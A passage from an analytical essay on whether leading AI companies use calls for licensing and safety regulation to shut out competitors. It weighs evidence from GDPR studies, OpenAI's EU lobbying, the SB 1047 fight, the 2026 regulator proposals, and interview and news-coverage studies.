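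Anderljung and colleagues recognised that better algorithms would let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so they suggested a compute threshold that would fall by a formula. Another option was to cover only models expected to be more capable than any already shown to be safe. This would exempt more developers as regulators learned which models were safe, but someone would have to judge a new model's capability in advance. "Frontier AI Regulation" also warned of "regulatory creep", in which officials gradually widen the list of dangerous abilities.

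The paper's appendix gives open-source developers a more specific reason to worry. Someone could download an exempt model and train it further until the total computing passed the threshold. As a possible solution, the authors proposed minimal requirements for open-sourcing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, these requirements could apply to models trained with as few as 10^24. A company that kept a model of that size on its own servers would not have to meet them. The authors also wanted a clear exemption for small and academic developers, but this proposal would weaken it for those who publish their weights.

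### Evidence from European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, offers some evidence on whether compliance rules concentrate a market. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement began on 25 May 2018. These vendors included companies that supply advertising or measure audiences.

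In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU residents. Websites were more likely to drop smaller vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. MediaPost, reporting on an early version of the study, said the largest fall was in advertising, where the average number of vendors dropped 24.3%, from 4.35 to 3.29.

In their working paper, Johnson and colleagues found that the effect had disappeared overall by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most. It is also uncertain how much of the effect came from compliance costs. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) noted in slides on the project that larger firms have more resources for compliance, but that websites may also prefer larger vendors because their products are better.

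The study supports the critics' general claim that a well-meant rule can help big companies, at least for a while. It is less informative about frontier licensing, because the GDPR covers small vendors as well as large ones. A licence with a high threshold would exempt most small developers, so the GDPR is most comparable to a licensing scheme whose exemption had failed.

### Whether licences would work

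A month before the white paper appeared, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law. Governments could watch data centres for large training runs, but as training got cheaper they would need "increasingly draconian surveillance measures". Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that training Falcon, then one of the best open models, could cost less than $1 million. A compute threshold might be easier to enforce, but they thought it would delay the problem by a few years at most.

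They also expected licensing to concentrate the industry, and argued this could make AI less safe. If thousands of apps depend on one company's model, a single security flaw affects them all. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

A licensing law could be unenforceable and still shut out competitors if honest startups obeyed it while criminals and foreign governments didn't. Licensing would then weaken competition and give the public little protection.

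Anderljung agreed that cheaper training would eventually put dangerous abilities within wider reach. He still thought licensing was worthwhile, because keeping a gap between the most capable models and those anyone could use would give society a few years to find the dangers and prepare defences, partly with the help of newer AI. This makes sense for software flaws, which people can fix before weaker attackers learn to exploit them. It is less reassuring for biological weapons because, as Anderljung acknowledged, the danger there depends on whether someone can make the weapon at all, even if others have better models.

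### Howard's objection

Howard took the possibility of very powerful AI seriously, and thought licensing would do the most harm in that case. If progress stalled, the rules might be unnecessary and lead to some capture, but "we can live with it". If progress continued, the rules could put extraordinary power in a few hands.

He reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that is impossible to misuse. A regulator that insisted on safety would therefore let the public use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. People inside the company would still have the full model and could use it to build better ones. Everyone else who wanted power would try to steal the model, train their own or get a job where they could control one. People would also compete to control the licensing board, because it would decide who could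 build the technology.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to license. They left open who should hold that power and what checks it would need.

Howard argues persuasively that unequal access is dangerous, but he blames licensing too much for it. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's weights in 2023, when no law required it to. Licensing could make the gap in access harder to close, especially by blocking open releases, but companies can create that gap without government help.

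Howard's own later complaint illustrates this. In a 2026 comment that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, he accused Anthropic of using its top model for frontier research while planning to obstruct others who tried to do the same. He said an easy way to slow AI's self-improvement would be for the leading lab to agree not to use its best model for such research, while everyone else had access to it. He didn't think people should try to slow self-improvement, but he said the arrangement would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. In 2023 he had wanted governments to regulate the use of AI and leave development alone. But to enforce such an arrangement, a government would have to know what a company was doing with its models during development, which is one of the things Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to be able to see.

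## What the companies did and what researchers found

The companies' lobbying is a partial test of the accusation, because different motives should lead to different behaviour when a government proposes an actual rule:

- A company that wants a barrier to entry should push for strict, binding rules and oppose exemptions for smaller developers.
- A company that mainly wants freedom to operate should resist binding rules, even if it praises regulation in general.
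- A company that sincerely fears the technology should accept rules that cost it money or delay its own products.

A company might support a strict rule because it fears competitors or because it fears catastrophe, so support is hard to interpret. Opposition is more informative, because a company that tries to defeat a strict rule is probably not counting on it to keep rivals out.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

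In 2022, before Altman asked the Senate for licences, OpenAI lobbied the European Union to soften its draft AI Act, which puts heavy duties on systems it classes as "high risk". Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described what the company asked for, using documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests.

In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they worried that the EU's proposed AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In a seven-page white paper that September, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a precursor to ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. It also wanted to be able to update models quickly for safety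 reasons without a long official assessment, and to have exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment, and it gave developers of powerful general-purpose models a fairly short list of duties. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to OpenAI.

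This looks like a company seeking freedom to operate. In May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the warning. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its comments in 2022 and that the Act had changed a great deal since. A company can also consistently want licences for powerful future models and object to a high-risk label for GPT-3. Still, OpenAI was resisting a strict rule that a legislature was already writing while supporting a licence that was only an idea.

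Weaker rules can favour incumbents too. Microsoft and Google argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models. Ng's proposal to regulate applications could also shift costs onto these smaller companies, although he wanted the duties to grow with the number of users.

### California's SB 1047

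The clearest test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety and security protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, though it would not have required them to get a license. The state's attorney general could have sued violators. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the bill would also have protected employees who reported dangerous models to the authorities.

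OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about the bill in letters they each sent on 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) opposed it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only the federal government had the expertise to deal with threats such as biological weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill. That was largely fair, because Kwon objected to a state having these powers and hardly discussed the duties the bill would impose.

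To show its support for federal action, OpenAI listed three bills it had endorsed in Congress. One would back the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, another would give researchers access to AI resources, and the third would fund education. As OpenAI described them, none would require developers to get a licence. Fifteen months after Altman asked for a licensing agency, the company opposed a milder binding law and named no federal bill that would replace it.

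Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It expected the bill to burden "larger entities like Anthropic" and exempt most smaller developers. It thought serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

This is the best evidence from 2024 of a leading company accepting a rule that would burden it. But in July Anthropic had offered support only if legislators amended the bill, and they adopted many of its changes. It had objected to penalties before any harm had happened and to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, that would issue detailed guidance. The amended bill narrowed those penalties and dropped the agency. Anthropic still complained about short deadlines for reporting incidents and about whistleblower protections that it considered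 too broad. Both would have applied to Anthropic as much as to its rivals, so the complaints look more like a wish for fewer constraints than a plan to exclude anyone.

Anthropic also stood to gain from the bill. SB 1047 required protocols similar to policies that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted. Months earlier, a former congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. That could explain Anthropic's support, but the competitors who would have had to catch up were mostly wealthy companies, because the bill focused on models that cost more than $100 million to train.

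Most of the industry was hostile to the bill. Google and Meta both sent Wiener letters of concern, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. Meta's letter objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of business groups called the bill beyond repair and pointed to the voluntary commitments that many of their members had made to the White House.

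If Google and OpenAI had wanted a law to burden open models, SB 1047 should have appealed to them. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said the bill favoured closed models over open ones and big companies with "armies of lawyers" over startups. Mozilla, which makes an open-source web browser and has long campaigned against large technology companies, also feared in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would concentrate the industry further and make AI less safe.

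The firm claimed that early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that some startups had raised that much from investors, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model. Its stronger argument, which Ng also made, was that ordinary progress in computing would bring startups under the law. The $100 million exemption partly addresses this, because a model that becomes cheap enough to train would be exempt.

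The firm's stronger point was that the exemption did not cover everyone who adapted a large model. It read the law as applying to any startup that downloaded a covered open model and changed it in any way, however little the startup spent. The firm also warned that the Frontier Model Division would have almost unlimited discretion to change the thresholds. Two weeks later, the amendments that Anthropic described removed that agency but gave some of its powers to another.

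Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

### From the 2025 hearing to the proposals of 2026

Altman moved further from licensing when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’*, noticed that he no longer mentioned AI safety, a subject that had filled his 2023 testimony. The hearing's topic, competition with China, explains some of this. But OpenAI had changed too. By the summer of 2024, half of the employees who had worked on long-term risks had left, and by the time of the hearing, almost a fifth of the company worked in sales.

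*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz, one of the accusers, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, one of the accused companies, among the founders of a political fund later in 2025. The fund pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Brockman's involvement doesn't commit OpenAI, but the alliance would be odd if OpenAI's leaders wanted strict rules to shut out the startups that Andreessen Horowitz invests in.

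In the summer of 2026 the leaders of three frontier companies were again asking for regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman each published a detailed proposal within about five weeks. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and wanted the United States to set the rules rather than individual states or rival countries.

| Author | Existing body it resembles | Who would run it | What it could do |
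|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency | Block a model's release from the first day |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers | A body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government | Review models voluntarily at first, and perhaps control access to the market later |
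| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | An international forum led by the United States | Certify countries and companies, using access to models and markets as leverage |

Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly praised Hassabis's plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Critics repeated the worry about capture, and Axios noted that a complex certification process would be much harder for startups and open-source developers than for the three companies.

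The proposals carry different risks. Amodei's agency could cost Anthropic the most, since it could block the sale of a finished product, but it would also be the highest barrier for a new competitor. Hassabis's body would depend on the industry for money. That might pay for experts a government could not afford, but it would give the companies leverage over their own examiner. Altman's forum would make access to frontier models a reward for following the rules, which would make countries more dependent on the companies that own those models.

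Amodei's proposal for an aviation-style agency was a change from 2024, when Anthropic opposed detailed rules as premature. But Anthropic wrote in a letter that year that such rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years" and named aerospace as an industry where they worked. The proposal, made two years later, is consistent with that letter.

OpenAI's shifts are harder to attribute to a growing sense of danger, because Altman was asking for less regulation in 2025 than in 2023 even though the company's models were more capable. The shifts fit Anderljung's cynical suggestion that companies support regulation once they expect it to happen. Senators were eager for a law in 2023, but by 2025 they were more interested in winning a race with China. In the summer of 2026 the government twice restricted or delayed frontier models over cybersecurity fears, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's.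 A company that expects officials to intervene anyway may prefer a procedure it can predict. But executives may also have shared those fears and concluded that the danger had grown, so the timing in 2026 also fits sincere concern.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues looked for capture by interviewing people who follow AI policy closely. The first author held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five were with academics and other researchers, and ten were with people from civil society, such as think tanks and advocacy groups. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

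Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said that AI companies did not yet have enough of a business to be building barriers around it. That reason is out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic now sell their models on a huge scale. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This argument is better, but it applies only at the frontier.

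Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues warned that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is still going on. They cited a study of Boston, where such an accusation helped justify deregulating the taxi industry.

The interviewer showed every interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Influence through academia came up in 10, companies' control of information in 9, and the status of technology executives and influence through the media in 7 each.

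Interviewees' examples of agenda-setting included companies warning of an arms race with China and publishing their own safety policies as a model for regulation. SB 1047, which came later, would have required protocols much like those policies. That could mean companies were writing their own rules, or that legislators were copying a good idea.

One interviewee said companies in Europe had pushed in the opposite direction from the one LeCun feared, trying to weaken the AI Act by stretching its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. Exemptions for small and open developers can protect competition, but companies can lobby for them too.

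The findings weigh against the idea that incumbents mainly wanted strict rules, but the sample was small and not random. It included no startup founders or venture investors, who would be among the first to notice a barrier to entry. People at think tanks and advocacy groups may also be more alert to weak rules than to burdensome ones. The number of people who mention a tactic is a poor guide to how well it works. The interviews were done before the United States had any regulation of general-purpose AI to enforce, so they could not cover how companies behave once a regulator exists.

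### Studies of news coverage and public comments

Two years later, Birhane and colleagues were more alarmed, calling corporate influence over AI regulation an emergency. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, hiring former officials, ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do. They then looked for these in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 from their own reading, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

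The researchers found 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles. Apart from efforts to influence public debate, the most common type involved breaking or stretching existing laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition. In 49 articles, they also found arguments that seemed to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

The readers identified 11 arguments, and none was that AI is too dangerous for small or open-source developers, the argument Ng and LeCun accused companies of using. The readers noted arguments in their own words, so they could have recorded this one if they had seen it as a justification for capture. This suggests that complaints about regulation were much more common in the news than demands for rules to exclude others.

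However, the counts depend heavily on who read the articles and which articles were chosen. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their answers they agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 and had no mechanism in common on 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the team's own reading but in 3% of the Reuters stories. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any rule. Many of the 249 instances would be attempts at influence rather than capture under Wei and colleagues' test, which requires a harmful outcome.

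In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) more systematically examined one channel of influence, the written comments that American agencies usually invite before they adopt a rule. A company could in theory use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material. The team analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

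Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. This agrees with the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned companies flooding officials with information. But a company that can meet officials privately has less need to persuade them through public comments. Tran and colleagues also cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. If so, companies could use talk of safety to avoid binding rules, the reverse of what Andreessen described.

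The argument that strict rules will benefit incumbents is still mostly theoretical. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench large companies, because a few companies gain a lot from a badly designed restriction while everyone else individually loses too little to organise against it. He would rather let courts apply general law on harm and fraud. The theory could still prove right about AI, since companies that fought a law may learn to use it against smaller rivals once it is in force.

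### Why motives are hard to establish

OpenAI's preference for federal rules shows how hard it is to infer a company's motives from its public position. Its leaders may have believed that national security belongs with the federal government, as Kwon wrote. They may have wanted to avoid complying with many different state laws. Or they may have expected Congress to do nothing, which would have made supporting a federal law an easy way to oppose the state bill. They could have written the same letter for any of these reasons. Motives can also differ within a company, where an executive who fears a catastrophe may work with a lobbyist whose job is to reduce costs.

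The outsiders Wei and colleagues interviewed could describe companies' meetings and requests, but they had to guess at the motives. Their guesses ranged from real concern for public safety to a wish to look good. Interviews with company staff would add some inside knowledge, though employees have an obvious reason to give the more flattering explanation.

Private documents are better evidence, especially when they differ from what a company says in public. The papers Perrigo described showed OpenAI asking for lighter duties in 2022, the year before Altman toured the world calling for regulation. But they too show only what the company requested, not why. OpenAI could have written the same white paper because it thought the high-risk label would do nothing for safety or because it only wanted to save money.
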